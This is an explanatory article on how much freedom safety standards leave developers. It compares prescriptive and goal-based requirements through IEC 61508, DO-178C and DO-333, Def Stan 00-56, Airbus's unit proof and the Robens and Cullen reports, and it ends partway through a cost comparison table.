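# Prescription and flexibility in safety standards: does allowing alternative means of compliance help or harm safe engineering?

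## What safety standards require, and how much choice they leave

Safety standards set requirements for designing, checking and operating things that can injure people, such as aircraft, chemical plants, railway signals and medical devices. Governments write some of these requirements into law. Professional and industry bodies write many more, which gain force when a regulator or customer accepts conformity as grounds for approving a product. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) wanted standards that show developers clearly what they must do to conform, let assessors judge conformity objectively, and give the public some assurance about the finished system.

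Safety requirements differ in how much choice they leave the developer. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) illustrates this with two rules for the same cliff. The first is "You shall install a 1 meter high rail at the edge of the cliff", and the second is "People shall be prevented from falling over the edge of the cliff". The first rule tells the landowner what to install, and the inspector can check it with little more than a tape measure. Under the second, the landowner may build a wall, plant a thorn hedge, move the path inland or close the site, but must then persuade the inspector that the chosen measure works.

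The rail rule is a prescriptive requirement because it specifies the action, method or design feature to use. The rule about falling is a goal-based requirement because it specifies the result and leaves the method to the developer. Penny and Eaton, who worked for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, and their co-authors from the consultancy Adelard favoured goal-based requirements. They objected to prescription partly because, if a child climbs through the rail and falls, the landowner has still done everything the law required, and the fault appears to lie with whoever wrote the rule. They traced the British interest in goal-based regulation largely to two official reports, Lord Robens's on health and safety at work (1972) and Lord Cullen's on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster (1990).

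### Means, ends and scope

The contrast between the rail and the goal combines three separate distinctions. A requirement can name a means or an end. It can address one hazard or the safety of the whole system. The assessor may or may not have the power to accept an alternative to what the text describes.

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), prepared at the request of the US pipeline safety regulator, sorts requirements into four types according to their scope and whether they specify means or ends. A "micro" requirement targets one contributor to an accident, while a "macro" requirement targets the ultimate problem. American car rules illustrate the difference in scope. Hundreds of separate safety standards cover lighting, braking, stability and the like, each directed at one factor in crashes or injuries. The fuel economy rules, by contrast, set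 an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leave the engineering to the manufacturer.

| Type | Example from the National Academies | A version for the cliff |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Install a particular type of valve | Put up a one-metre rail |
| Micro-ends | Show that everyone can leave a building within a set time | Keep people from going over the edge |
| Macro-means | Set up and run a safety management programme | Survey the whole site for dangers, write a plan and review it every year |
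| Macro-ends | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Let no visitor come to harm anywhere on the site |

Unlike the other types, macro-ends requirements contain no instructions. They work mainly through the threat of liability or penalties if harm occurs, and a firm that fears the penalty may well put up the rail voluntarily.

The usual labels fit this grid badly. "Prescriptive" usually refers to micro-means rules and is often meant as a criticism. "Performance-based" sounds like praise, and the National Academies found it applied to two quite different things, micro-ends rules such as the evacuation time and macro-means rules such as the management programme. A macro-means rule requires a firm to carry out certain activities and does not let it substitute others, so it is prescriptive in the ordinary sense, and it does not require any particular level of performance. Cary Coglianese,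 a member of the committee, and Thomas Menzies, its staff director, complained in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* that regulatory professionals had for years put too much weight on such labels.

The term "goal-based" is no more reliable. The National Academies' loose map of common terms places it under macro-means, although the cliff rule that Penny and colleagues used to introduce the idea plainly specifies an end. The mismatch arises because the regulator's objective differs subtly from the developer's, as Penny and colleagues observed when describing SW01, a draft British regulation for air traffic control software. The developer must make the risk tolerable, while the regulator needs arguments and evidence that it is tolerable, and a safe system without them does not qualify. So a regime that begins with a goal usually ends up requiring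 a specific action from developers, which is to build and submit a case.

### Permission to depart from the text

The four types leave out permission to depart from a rule, which the National Academies mention only in passing when they call micro-means rules inflexible "short of waiver or revocation". Yet this permission can affect how much choice a rule leaves more than the rule's wording does. If the rail rule also allowed "any other barrier that the inspector accepts as equally safe", the landowner would have much of the freedom that the goal would have given. A rule that names an end can also restrict choice. If it requires an electrical component to pass a specified test for shock resistance, the manufacturer can choose the design but not how to prove its shock resistance.

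The *means of compliance* is the method and evidence a developer uses to show that a requirement is met. An *alternative means of compliance* is a method other than the published one that the assessor accepts as meeting the same requirement. The amount of choice in a standard therefore depends on both its wording and what assessors will accept, but a reader of the document can see only the wording.

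### Assessors, assurance levels and safety cases

An assessor is the regulator, certifier or independent body that decides whether a developer has met a requirement. For an airliner, the assessor is a public authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. In British defence work, the Ministry of Defence decides, and it may appoint an independent safety auditor to examine the contractor's work.

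Most standards use an *assurance level*, a grade that depends on how bad a failure would be and determines how much evidence the developer must produce. Software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces therefore needs more evidence than software that runs the cabin entertainment. The levels mean different things in different standards. SW01 had five, which graded the depth and rigour of the argument that the regulator wanted to see, and Penny and colleagues warned readers not to confuse them with levels used in other standards to steer developers towards suitable engineering practices. They also thought that a regulator should ask for more from a project with a novel design, an inexperienced contractor or a long chain of subcontractors, but they could not find an acceptable way to put that judgement into a published rule.

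A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a developer claims that an air traffic controller's screen refreshes within the required number of seconds. In Penny and colleagues' terms, timing measurements on the delivered software are direct evidence for the claim. Records showing that the test equipment was accurate and that the tested software was the version delivered are backing evidence, which gives the assessor reason to trust the measurements. For the higher levels, SW01 also called for a second, independent argument in case the main one had missed something.

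The common definition of a safety case also requires it to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, objected that those adjectives do not belong in a definition, because a document can be a safety case and still be a bad one. In practice, this means that after a developer delivers a safety case, someone still has to check whether its argument is good.

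### How three standards are worded

Software standards mostly contain requirements for how people develop and check a product, and far fewer for how the finished product behaves, so engineers call them *process-based*. They focus on process because testing often can't show that a critical system is reliable enough. Penny and colleagues put the limit of convincing test evidence at a mean time before failure of about 100,000 hours, or just over eleven years of continuous running, and critical systems often have to do better. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter, likewise links the emphasis on process to the lack of a practical statistical way to assess software risk at the levels safety requires.

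IEC 61508 has the most specific wording of the standards that come up most often in this debate. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts, and Part 3 covers software. Developers must use appropriate techniques in each phase, and tables in the annexes list the candidates, with recommendations that vary by *safety integrity level*, the standard's version of an assurance level. According to *Using a Goal-Based Approach to Improve the IEC 61508-3 Software Safety Standard* (Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, 2015), the highly recommended verification techniques at level 3 include static analysis (examining code without running it) and dynamic testing, but not formal proof.

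A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique after writing down the reasons and agreeing the omission with the assessor during planning. Myklebust and colleagues nonetheless judged IEC 61508 "in practice a prescriptive standard". Someone who wants to use a method missing from the tables has to consult the assessor, and the outcome depends heavily on that assessor's opinion. Myklebust and colleagues had used the standard both as developers and as an assessor, though they were also campaigning for a goal-based edition. Their analysis shows that the tables also leave a good deal open. For example, the tables list boundary value analysis (testing at the edges of the range of permitted inputs) without indicating how much of it is enough. The standard also includes a warning that choosing techniques from the tables does not by itself guarantee the required integrity. The draft of the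 next edition, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the main guide to selecting techniques as a normative annex, which means it is part of the standard proper.

DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, is written in a different style. Joyce (2011), in *Objective vs. Prescriptive Standards for Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, compared how the previous edition, DO-178B, and IEC 61508 handled partitioning, the separation that stops one piece of software from disturbing another. DO-178B set an objective, "Software partitioning is confirmed", while IEC 61508 listed restrictions on programmers, with no dynamic objects or variables and only limited use of interrupts, pointers and recursion. Joyce imagined an assessor citing the list to reject an engineer's formal proof of partitioning. The scene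 exaggerates, since IEC 61508 leaves room for a justified omission, but the proof would meet DO-178B's objective directly and would be accepted under IEC 61508 only as an exception to the list.

RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE produced DO-178C together. The series began in 1982, the 1992 edition was a complete rewrite, and a joint committee finished the present edition in 2011, under instructions to keep the approach objective-based and independent of any particular technology. An *objective* is one assurance requirement. Even at the lower levels of criticality, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements comply with the wider system's requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can each be traced to their origin. The levels run from A to E according to the worst effect that misbehaving software could have on the aircraft.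 Level A has the most rigorous objectives, and Level E has none.

Joyce classed this family of standards as objective-based, and therefore the opposite of prescriptive, but many other people call DO-178C prescriptive. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway attributed this to the large number of assurance requirements in such standards and to the way those requirements are written, in terms of a model software development process with its phases and documents. Developers may still typically meet the spirit of each requirement in any appropriate way, and DO-178C explicitly allows alternative methods if the certifier agrees.

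Holloway and Graydon spent several years working out, for the FAA, the argument implicit in DO-178C, and were surprised to find that almost none of the activities described in the document belonged in it. The text lets an applicant "adopt alternative activities to those described", subject to approval, so they concluded that the activities are only suggestions. The developer must still meet the listed objectives, and these prescribe some of the process because so many concern reviews, plans, test coverage and other intermediate products. Graydon and Holloway noted that none of the objectives directly measures what the software contributes to the safety of the aircraft. A developer can choose how to review the requirements, but cannot skip the review on the grounds that the finished software works.

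Applicants can also propose not to use DO-178C at all. The FAA circular that recognises the standard, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of satisfying the aircraft regulations. Applicants who follow the circular must do so in all applicable respects. In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) permits another route if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it for the product concerned. Aircraft developers therefore have choice both within the standard and about whether to use it, but in both cases they need an assessor's consent.

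UK Defence Standard 00-56 is reputed to be the most open of the three. According to Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, the Ministry of Defence moved away from mandating specific processes in Issue 3, released in January 2005, and required suppliers to justify their systems through safety cases. Issue 8, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), keeps the safety case, in which contractors justify their choice of methods, tools and techniques. A note in Issue 8 states that the standard is not prescriptive about these. It has no table of recommended techniques like those in IEC 61508, and the ministry imposes no scheme of integrity levels of its own.

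Much of Issue 8 nevertheless consists of instructions. A contractor must run a safety management system, agree a safety management plan, keep a log of hazards, commission audits and deliver up to eight kinds of safety document, depending on the contract. Issue 8 even fixes the order of preference among remedies, with eliminating a hazard at the top and protective clothing well down the list. The ministry also changed every "should" to "shall" in this issue to remove commercial ambiguity. A contractor can depart from these clauses only by formal agreement, after explaining how the alternative meets their intent or why compliance is unnecessary. Most of this is what the National Academies call macro-means regulation, and it leaves the contractor much more freedom in engineering than in management.

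The three standards also overlap in use. The UK Ministry of Defence encourages contractors to apply civil standards where possible, such as DO-178 for aircraft, so a supplier working under the most open of the three may spend most of its effort meeting the objectives of another. Penny and colleagues expected this overlap. They regarded conformity to DO-178B or IEC 61508 as useful evidence within a goal-based argument, but thought developers would probably also need evidence about the product itself, from testing, analysis or experience in service.

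### Two questions

Engineers and regulators disagree about whether this freedom is good. In *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, Holloway and Johnson (2014) describe the usual positions. Critics of prescription say it slows or blocks new technology, including technology that would improve safety. Critics of flexibility reply that an assessor who checks conformity to fixed methods needs to understand only those methods, while one who must accept any method with a good enough argument needs to understand all of them and be a logician as well. Holloway and Johnson found this reply plausible, almost self-evident, but noted that nobody had tested it. They outlined a survey and some small experiments that might test it, but thought the chance of recruiting enough regulators was minuscule.

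The questions are whether freedom to choose the means of compliance makes systems safer or less safe, and whether anyone can tell. Graydon and Holloway wrote that little is known about whether software safety standards work at all, even in aviation, which has an excellent safety record. Freedom to choose the means makes this harder to find out, because two developers who conform to the same standard may have done quite different things.

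## How a developer gets an alternative method accepted

A developer who wants to depart from the usual methods needs an assessor's agreement. Civil aviation has an unusually well-documented procedure for this. Under DO-178C, the applicant (the company seeking approval) writes a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, explaining how the software will meet each objective that applies at its assurance level. The certifier agrees to the means of compliance by approving the plan. At the end of the project, the applicant submits a Software Accomplishment Summary. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, describes it as basically a completed version of the plan.

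### Proposing an alternative under DO-178C

An applicant proposing an alternative method uses the same two documents but has more to explain. The FAA's *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011) gives the most detailed instructions. The FAA still lists this circular as active, although it refers throughout to the previous edition of the standard.

The applicant begins with introductory meetings and a preliminary plan, and should have the agency's agreement before using the alternative. For each objective or activity the alternative would replace, the applicant documents the requirement's purpose and explains how the alternative serves it. For example, structural coverage analysis measures how much of the code the developer's tests have exercised. According to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, it aims to expose gaps in the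 test cases, inadequate requirements and code that no requirement calls for. A developer who does not plan to run those tests cannot measure their coverage, but can propose another way to find the same faults.

The applicant must also show that the alternative gives the same level of assurance as DO-178B, using best practice, research findings or other scientific evidence. The FAA normally responds with an issue paper, which describes the proposal, tracks whether the agency has accepted it and records how the two sides resolved any problems. The responsible office can approve some proposals without one, depending on their scope and complexity. After the work is done, the accomplishment summary lists any deviations from the plan and any open problem reports, and explains why they do not affect safety. The applicant should also say how the alternative will affect later modifications to the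 software, including how engineers will retest it.

"The same level of assurance" has no unit of measurement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software developed at a given level, so an applicant cannot show that an alternative method achieves a better rate than the usual one. The applicant and the regulator have to compare the methods objective by objective and use their judgement. The FAA therefore tells applicants that the effort needed for approval will depend partly on its own ability to determine compliance.

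### The alternatives in section 12.3

DO-178C discusses some alternative methods in section 12.3, but an applicant must still get the certifier's agreement to use them in each case. One is exhaustive input testing, which suits a component with few enough possible inputs that developers can test them all. A component that reads a single 16-bit number has 65,536 possible inputs, but one that reads two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test.

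Section 12.3 also covers the verification of multiple-version dissimilar software, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes. According to a note, the section's discussion of the versions' independence is not grounds for a lower software level. The section gives no guidance on software reliability models, which predict failures from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, because the methods available when the committee wrote DO-178C "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

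The last of these alternatives is product service history, the record of the software in use. The 2011 edition greatly expanded this part, and an applicant now has to show that the earlier use was relevant and that there was enough of it. Enough use can be hard to accumulate. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 99 per cent confident that the rate is below one failure in a billion hours, an engineer needs this probability to be 0.01 at that rate, which requires about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take some 1,500 years to accumulate those hours. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the same 4.6 billion figure from an advisory annex of IEC 61508, for continuously operating software at the highest integrity level.

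Daniels and Tudor also reject the constant rate. They describe a program that counts its runs in a 16-bit counter, works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. They also report strong industry pressure to accept off-the-shelf and open-source software based on its service history. RTCA and EUROCAE have directed a joint committee to write guidance on this.

DO-178B's version of this list included formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. The current list omits them, largely because of what happened when companies tried to use them.

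### Proof in place of unit tests

The best-known case is Airbus. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues, 1999) describes an early experiment there, and by 2002 the company was using proof in production. Its engineers called the technique unit proof because it replaced unit testing, in which developers run each small piece of a program separately and check the results against its detailed requirements. Airbus used it on parts of the critical software for the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

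An invented component shows how it works. Suppose a function receives a commanded angle *c* for a control surface and must limit it to 25 degrees either way. Its requirement has three cases:

- if *c* is greater than 25, return 25;
- if *c* is less than −25, return −25;
- otherwise, return *c*.

There is also an assumption, called a precondition, that *c* is a number between −180 and 180.

A tester would compile the function, run it with inputs such as 0, 24, 25, 26 and 180, and check each answer. Correct answers would give some confidence that the function also handles 31.7 degrees correctly, but would not prove it. A proof tool works backwards from the required result along each path through the source code, computing what must be true at the start for the result to be right. A theorem prover then tries to show that those conditions always hold. This function has one path for each case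 in the requirement, and every permitted *c* follows exactly one of them, so a successful proof covers all permitted inputs. If the programmer had typed 52 instead of 25 in the first comparison, an input of 31.7 would take the last path and be returned unchanged, and the proof would fail.

Airbus engineers wrote the requirements in logical form during detailed design, before anyone wrote the C code. They then used a tool called Caveat to prove, one function at a time, that the code met its requirements. The proof covers only the source code, but the aircraft runs a compiled program on a physical processor, so Airbus needed other evidence as well. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes that evidence, as do Moy and Ledinot.

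| What the proof leaves out | Evidence that fills the gap |
|---|---|
| Errors introduced by the compiler | Analysis of the compiled code, to check that the proved properties still hold |
| Hardware faults and timing | Integration tests on the real hardware, with a separate calculation of the longest possible running time |
| Run-time errors, such as division by zero, that can invalidate a proof | Coding rules, tests and reviews, or a tool that searches for such errors |
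| Another function that misunderstands what this one does | Integration tests |
| Inputs that break the precondition | A check that every assumption used in the proof is true |
| Code that can never run | An independent manual review |
| Faults in the proof tool | Trials on representative cases with known answers |
| A wrong requirement | Reviews against the higher-level requirements, and integration tests |

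Some of these gaps count against the alternative more than others. If the control surface can safely move only 20 degrees, the requirement is wrong, and the proof will confirm that the code implements a dangerous limit. Unit tests written from the same requirement would confirm it too, so replacing them with proof loses nothing here, even though Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in fielded systems tend to lie in the requirements. Replacing them does lose evidence about the compiler, because unit tests exercise the compiled program and a source-code proof does not. Airbus therefore had to supply new evidence to make up the loss.

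Souyris and colleagues found that running fewer software tests also reduces the chances of finding hardware defects early. New aircraft often have new computers as well as new software, and large test campaigns on the real machine reveal faults in those computers. An applicant who shows only that an alternative meets a method's official purpose could miss a benefit like this, because unit tests are not meant to find hardware faults.

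The certifiers' main difficulty was coverage. A proof is exhaustive for each property, but the set of properties may be incomplete. Airbus argued that its set was complete and supported this with further proofs and reviews. Moy and Ledinot reported that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even with these extra checks, mainly because engineers could easily rerun proofs during maintenance. They gave no figures for Airbus, and the article was written by people from companies that used or sold proof tools and from a French aerospace laboratory.

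### How the alternative became a published method

Airbus obtained this approval under DO-178B, which mentioned formal methods as an alternative but left the applicant to make the whole case for them. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) reports that persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". Many of DO-178B's objectives referred explicitly to testing, so a developer had no obvious way to use a proof to meet them. Other users complained to RTCA and EUROCAE. One wrote that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project and that the certification route was poorly documented.

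According to Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, industry asked the two organisations to state in the revised standard that formal methods were an acceptable alternate means of compliance. To keep the main text technology-neutral, the committee wrote supplements, each of which adds, changes or deletes objectives for developers who use a particular technique. Joyce belonged to the formal methods subgroup, set up in 2005, which also included staff from Airbus, Dassault Aviation, NASA, the FAA and EASA. The subgroup's work was published in December 2011 as DO-333. This supplement documents the A380 case, according to Military Embedded Systems.

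DO-333 replaces structural coverage analysis with four other activities. Developers must show that they have verified every requirement and justified every assumption. They must show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition and an input condition for every output. They must look for unintended data flows between inputs and outputs, and for code that matches no requirement. DO-333 also requires the analysis method to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.

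Since then, applicants have not had to argue from scratch that a proof can count as evidence. If a project uses a supplement, EASA expects the plan to state which objectives from which document apply to each component, and how the planned work will satisfy them. The certifier still has to judge whether the plan is adequate. Joyce saw several open questions, including what evidence would convince an authority that a method is sound, and how to show that a simplified mathematical model is faithful to the original.

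DO-333 also set the conditions a developer must meet to earn credit. Joyce noted that some formal tools are unsound by design and some models deliberately leave out details that matter, yet engineers value them because they find many problems. A developer can use them to find bugs but cannot count their results as verification under DO-333. The supplement made one alternative much easier to propose, but it also added new prescriptions.

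### Equivalent safety and justified omissions

American aviation law allows another kind of departure, the finding of an *equivalent level of safety*. Under 14 CFR 21.21, the regulation on type certificates, the FAA can approve a design that does not comply with an airworthiness provision if other factors make it as safe as one that does.

The phrase resembles the "equivalent level of safety assurance" that the FAA's circular requires of software alternatives, but the two apply to different things. At the cliff, a landowner would need an equivalent-safety finding to leave out the mandatory rail because a thorn hedge keeps people just as safe. If the landowner installed the rail but wanted to prove its strength by calculation instead of a load test, that would need an alternative means of compliance. Airbus's unit proof was an alternative means of compliance, since it changed the evidence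 about the software but not the regulatory requirements for the aircraft.

A developer who wanted to use unit proof at safety integrity level 3 under IEC 61508 would need the assessor to accept a written reason for omitting some of the testing. Myklebust and colleagues report that too many factors affect software integrity for any algorithm to pick the right combination of techniques for every application. The assessor must therefore decide whether the remaining techniques are enough. The assessor also uses judgement under DO-178C, but there the developer and assessor can at least start from the objective the omitted test was meant to meet.

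British nuclear regulation allows for cases where the usual evidence is missing altogether. If an assessor finds weaknesses in how a supplier produced a system, the licensee must apply "compensating measures" aimed at those weaknesses. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) describes how this works for instruments designed decades ago whose development records have disappeared. Assessors can sometimes rely on testing, analysis of the code and years of fault reports instead. But if the manufacturer never kept track of versions, good test results may be of little use, because nobody can show that they apply to the instrument being installed.

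### How SW01 limits the argument

The draft British rule for air traffic control software, SW01, dealt with that problem directly. It left the choice of methods to the service provider but set four assurance objectives that every safety argument had to meet:

- *Configuration consistency*: all the evidence comes from a known version of the software and its data.
- *Requirements validity*: the safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for the system to be safe.
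- *Requirements satisfaction*: the software meets those requirements.
- *Requirements traceability*: engineers can follow each requirement through the design into the code, and the software's other functions do no harm.

Penny and colleagues wanted these limits because a provider could rely on any of the many safety standards from different industries. Without common limits, the regulator could have accepted much weaker assurance from one supplier than from another. They also hoped to deter providers from preparing arguments that had no chance of success.

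A safety requirement had to cover every relevant attribute of the software's behaviour, such as its timing, accuracy and response to overload, and a provider who left one out had to explain why. The provider could use evidence from testing, service experience or analysis, but each needed both direct and backing evidence, as rigorous as the assurance evidence level required.

Suppose an air traffic supplier used unit proof under SW01. The proof would be direct evidence, from analysis, that the software satisfied a functional requirement, and the trials of the proof tool would be backing evidence. At the higher levels, the supplier would still need a second, independent argument, and Penny and colleagues thought that evidence from a single source was unlikely to be enough for the most severe hazards. The supplier might well have to test the component too. SW01 allowed a wider choice of methods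 than DO-178B, but on this point it could have required more work from a supplier than Airbus's certifiers did.

### What it costs to ask

Critics argue that these arrangements are still prescriptive in practice, because justifying an alternative takes time and the assessor may still refuse it. The rules give this some support. The FAA warns that proposing an alternative late in a project may delay it, and that other authorities may reject an alternative the FAA has accepted, which is a serious risk for anyone selling aircraft internationally. Its guide for engineers says they will generally need technical specialists to help evaluate an assurance case, the kind of structured argument that DO-178C suggests for justifying an alternative. EASA lets companies continue using older DO-178B processes on new projects, but if those processes include formal methods, the agency must already have accepted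 them on a previous certified project, which a newcomer does not have.

Formal methods are another example. DO-178B allowed for them in 1992, but applicants waited 19 years for published guidance on how to earn credit for them. The need for persuasion doesn't explain the whole delay, because the tools also had to mature and the committee had a whole standard to revise.

Whether approval is worth seeking depends on how likely it is and how many software releases will use the method. Dassault Aviation experimented with automated proof to replace a manual analysis of how the flight control software of its Falcon business jets handles abnormal inputs. Moy and Ledinot put the setup at about one person-month and the saving at about one person-month per release. Suppose, for illustration, that winning approval took another six person-months. If approval were certain, the company would break even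 at the seventh release. If the chance were one in two, and the company did the setup only after approval, it would need 13 releases to break even on average. A manufacturer that updates the same software for decades might accept those odds, but a small supplier with a single product probably would not.

Airbus had also worked on proof with research laboratories for years, and two of its engineers sat on the subgroup that wrote DO-333. Its success shows that certifiers will accept a substantial alternative, at least from a company with those advantages.

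Yet the difficulty of approval only partly explains why developers keep to familiar methods. Some years after DO-333 had made proof a published method, Airbus engineers Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues reviewed the company's progress in *Formalise to automate* and found that most avionics processes still relied on informal specifications and handwritten tests. They blamed designs not written in a formal language, test systems that did not work with formal methods, and tools that did not work with one another. Their remedy was to rebuild the design process so that engineers could choose proof or testing for each function. They aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent.

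British contractors had similar trouble under goal-based defence standards, which gave them more freedom from the start. Penny and colleagues reported that some struggled to produce reasonable arguments because they had few safety specialists, brought them in after the design was finished, or had never collected the necessary evidence. Much of the difficulty for these firms came from within their own organisations, and a more willing assessor would not have removed it.

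Nobody has published a count of the alternatives that assessors refused or that developers dropped before asking for approval. Neither Souyris and colleagues nor Moy and Ledinot said how long Airbus spent persuading its certifiers. The published cases are mostly successes reported by the people who achieved them, so they cannot show how often the time and expense of seeking approval deter developers from proposing a better method.

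## Theory: when flexibility should help and when it should harm

The modern case for letting developers choose their methods comes largely from the Robens and Cullen reports. Lord Robens's committee examined more than a century of workplace safety law at a time when about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. Lord Cullen led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. Both thought Britain relied too heavily on detailed rules, which they said shift responsibility from the firm to the regulator, preserve old practice and cannot fit varied designs.

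### Responsibility and the temptation to save money

The Robens committee thought detailed rules made people passive. Ashton (2022), in *Reflections on Robens*, quotes its complaint that people were "heavily conditioned" to see safety as a matter of rules imposed from outside. The committee called apathy the most important single cause of accidents at work, and did not expect more regulations and inspectors to cure it. According to Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, Cullen similarly thought prescriptive rules encouraged a compliance mentality, when offshore operators should have been assessing the risks of their own workplaces. His remedy was to require a safety case for each installation.

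But a firm that is responsible for safety also has to pay for it. A better method often costs money now, while the harm from a worse one may come years later, fall on other people or never happen at all. Critics of Robens saw this problem immediately. The Labour MP Neil Kinnock summed up the committee's philosophy as "If we have less law, we shall have more safety." The Trades Union Congress had already told the committee that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties.

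The committee found most of its examples of good self-regulation in large organisations, and it admired one firm whose accident rate was about a fifth of its industry's. It also wrote that the best managements needed no persuasion or pressure, so their example shows little about how a firm that would rather save the money will use its freedom. That kind of firm's behaviour depends heavily on the penalty, and Payne (2018), in *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*, quotes the committee's view that the available penalties fell far short of what might make a real impact, particularly on larger firms.

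After Piper Alpha, the sociologist Woolfson made a similar complaint in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*. He accused the oil industry of dismissing any specific target as "old-fashioned" and using the language of goal-setting to keep wide discretion. Woolfson was writing as an opponent of the industry, but the behaviour he described is what one would expect from firms that pay for precautions and do not bear all the cost of accidents.

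### Old lessons and new designs

Penny and colleagues argue that prescriptive rules contain the best engineering practice of the time they were written, and that where technology moves quickly they may eventually stop firms from adopting current best practice. Slow drafting makes this worse. The Robens committee found that regulations took an average of five years to go from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Offshore, Parliament passed an enabling act in 1971, but officials did not complete the set of eleven regulations until 1980. Paterson points out that the rules on well control came last, after several of the large North Sea platforms had been producing oil for years.

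The committee also reported that only one in six of the accidents notified under the Factories Act involved a breach of a specific regulation. It concluded that the law concentrated on physical matters such as machine guards and ventilation, and neglected training and organisation. The statistic is weak evidence of whether the rules worked, because a low share of breaches is compatible with both useless rules and very good ones. If every factory obeyed a rule on machine guards, and the guards prevented every accident of that kind, none of the remaining accidents would involve a breach of the rule. To tell useless rules from good ones, the committee would have needed to know how many accidents would have happened without the rules.

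Rules written in hindsight also have value. The committee criticised piecemeal law by quoting the social reformer Sidney Webb, who wrote in 1910 that each new safety statute "aimed at remedying a single ascertained evil". But this also means that each statute dealt with a danger that had already hurt people. A developer new to the field may never have heard of the accident behind a rule. Even Bryan Harvey, the Chief Inspector of Factories and a supporter of reform, thought that industry had brought some of the traditional physical hazards under control during the years of detailed regulation.

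Britain had also tried doing without such rules offshore. The first licences, in 1964, required companies to follow the minister's safety instructions, and the minister told them to follow an industry code that had no legal force. In December 1965 the drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank and thirteen people died. The inquiry asked for statutory rules with credible sanctions, which led to the prescriptive regime that Cullen later criticised. The earlier arrangement is a poor test of goal-based regulation because nobody had to submit a safety case and the government did hardly any checking.

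### Who understands the design

A prescriptive rule can specify a good valve, but it cannot easily deal with how a particular valve, pump and alarm will interact on a particular platform. Cullen thought such rules badly suited to the risks from these interactions. In *The public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster*, an article for the drilling trade, he called for the regulations to be completely rewritten to allow more site-specific and flexible designs. Penny and colleagues likewise held that the innovator is better placed than the regulator to ensure that a new design is safe. Paterson describes a government that starts out knowing much less than the oil industry and has no realistic hope of keeping up with its technology.

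A regulator who knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to judge an alternative means of compliance. Officials can consult for years when writing a rule, but to judge an alternative they have to find the weak point in an argument written by people who know the design better than they do.

Cullen's answer was to build a stronger regulator and keep some fixed requirements. Barrell, who ran the new Offshore Safety Division, describes the result in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). The division began in April 1991 with about 100 staff and planned to have about 400 three years later. The government promised to raise its funding from £13 million to £35 million a year. Some of that paid for more ordinary inspection, but the division also had to read, question and formally accept a safety case for every installation. Barrell rejected the idea that operators could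 negotiate everything case by case, and noted that Cullen had wanted tough minimum acceptance standards.

### Write once or judge every time

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow published a model of expenses like these in 1992. Legal economists use "standard" to mean an open-ended legal requirement, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which is close to what engineers call a goal. Kaplow's later restatement, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), distinguishes rules from standards only by when the law gets its content. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply. A standard would ban the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous.

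The rule takes more work to write, because someone has to research every substance in advance, including those nobody will ever release. But the open-ended version is harder to apply, since every firm has to work out what it requires and the adjudicator has to decide each case individually. So the best choice depends a good deal on how many cases there will be.

Made-up figures can illustrate how this applies to safety requirements. Suppose a regulator is choosing between a goal and a rule for a type of control system.

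- The rule costs £2,000,000 to write. It suits nine projects in ten, but the tenth wastes £200,000 on work that does not fit its design.
- The goal costs almost nothing to write, but every project spends £50,000 on working out and defending its own method.
- The regulator could also publish the rule and accept alternatives to it. The projects that the rule does not fit would then spend £50,000 on an alternative and avoid the £200,000 of waste.

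For *n* projects, the goal costs £50,000*n*. The rule alone costs £2,000,000 + £20,000*n*, since one project in ten loses £200,000. The rule with alternatives costs £2,000,000 + £5,000*n*.

| Number of projects | Goal | Rule alone | Rule with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | £1,000,000 | £2,400,000 | £2,100,000 |
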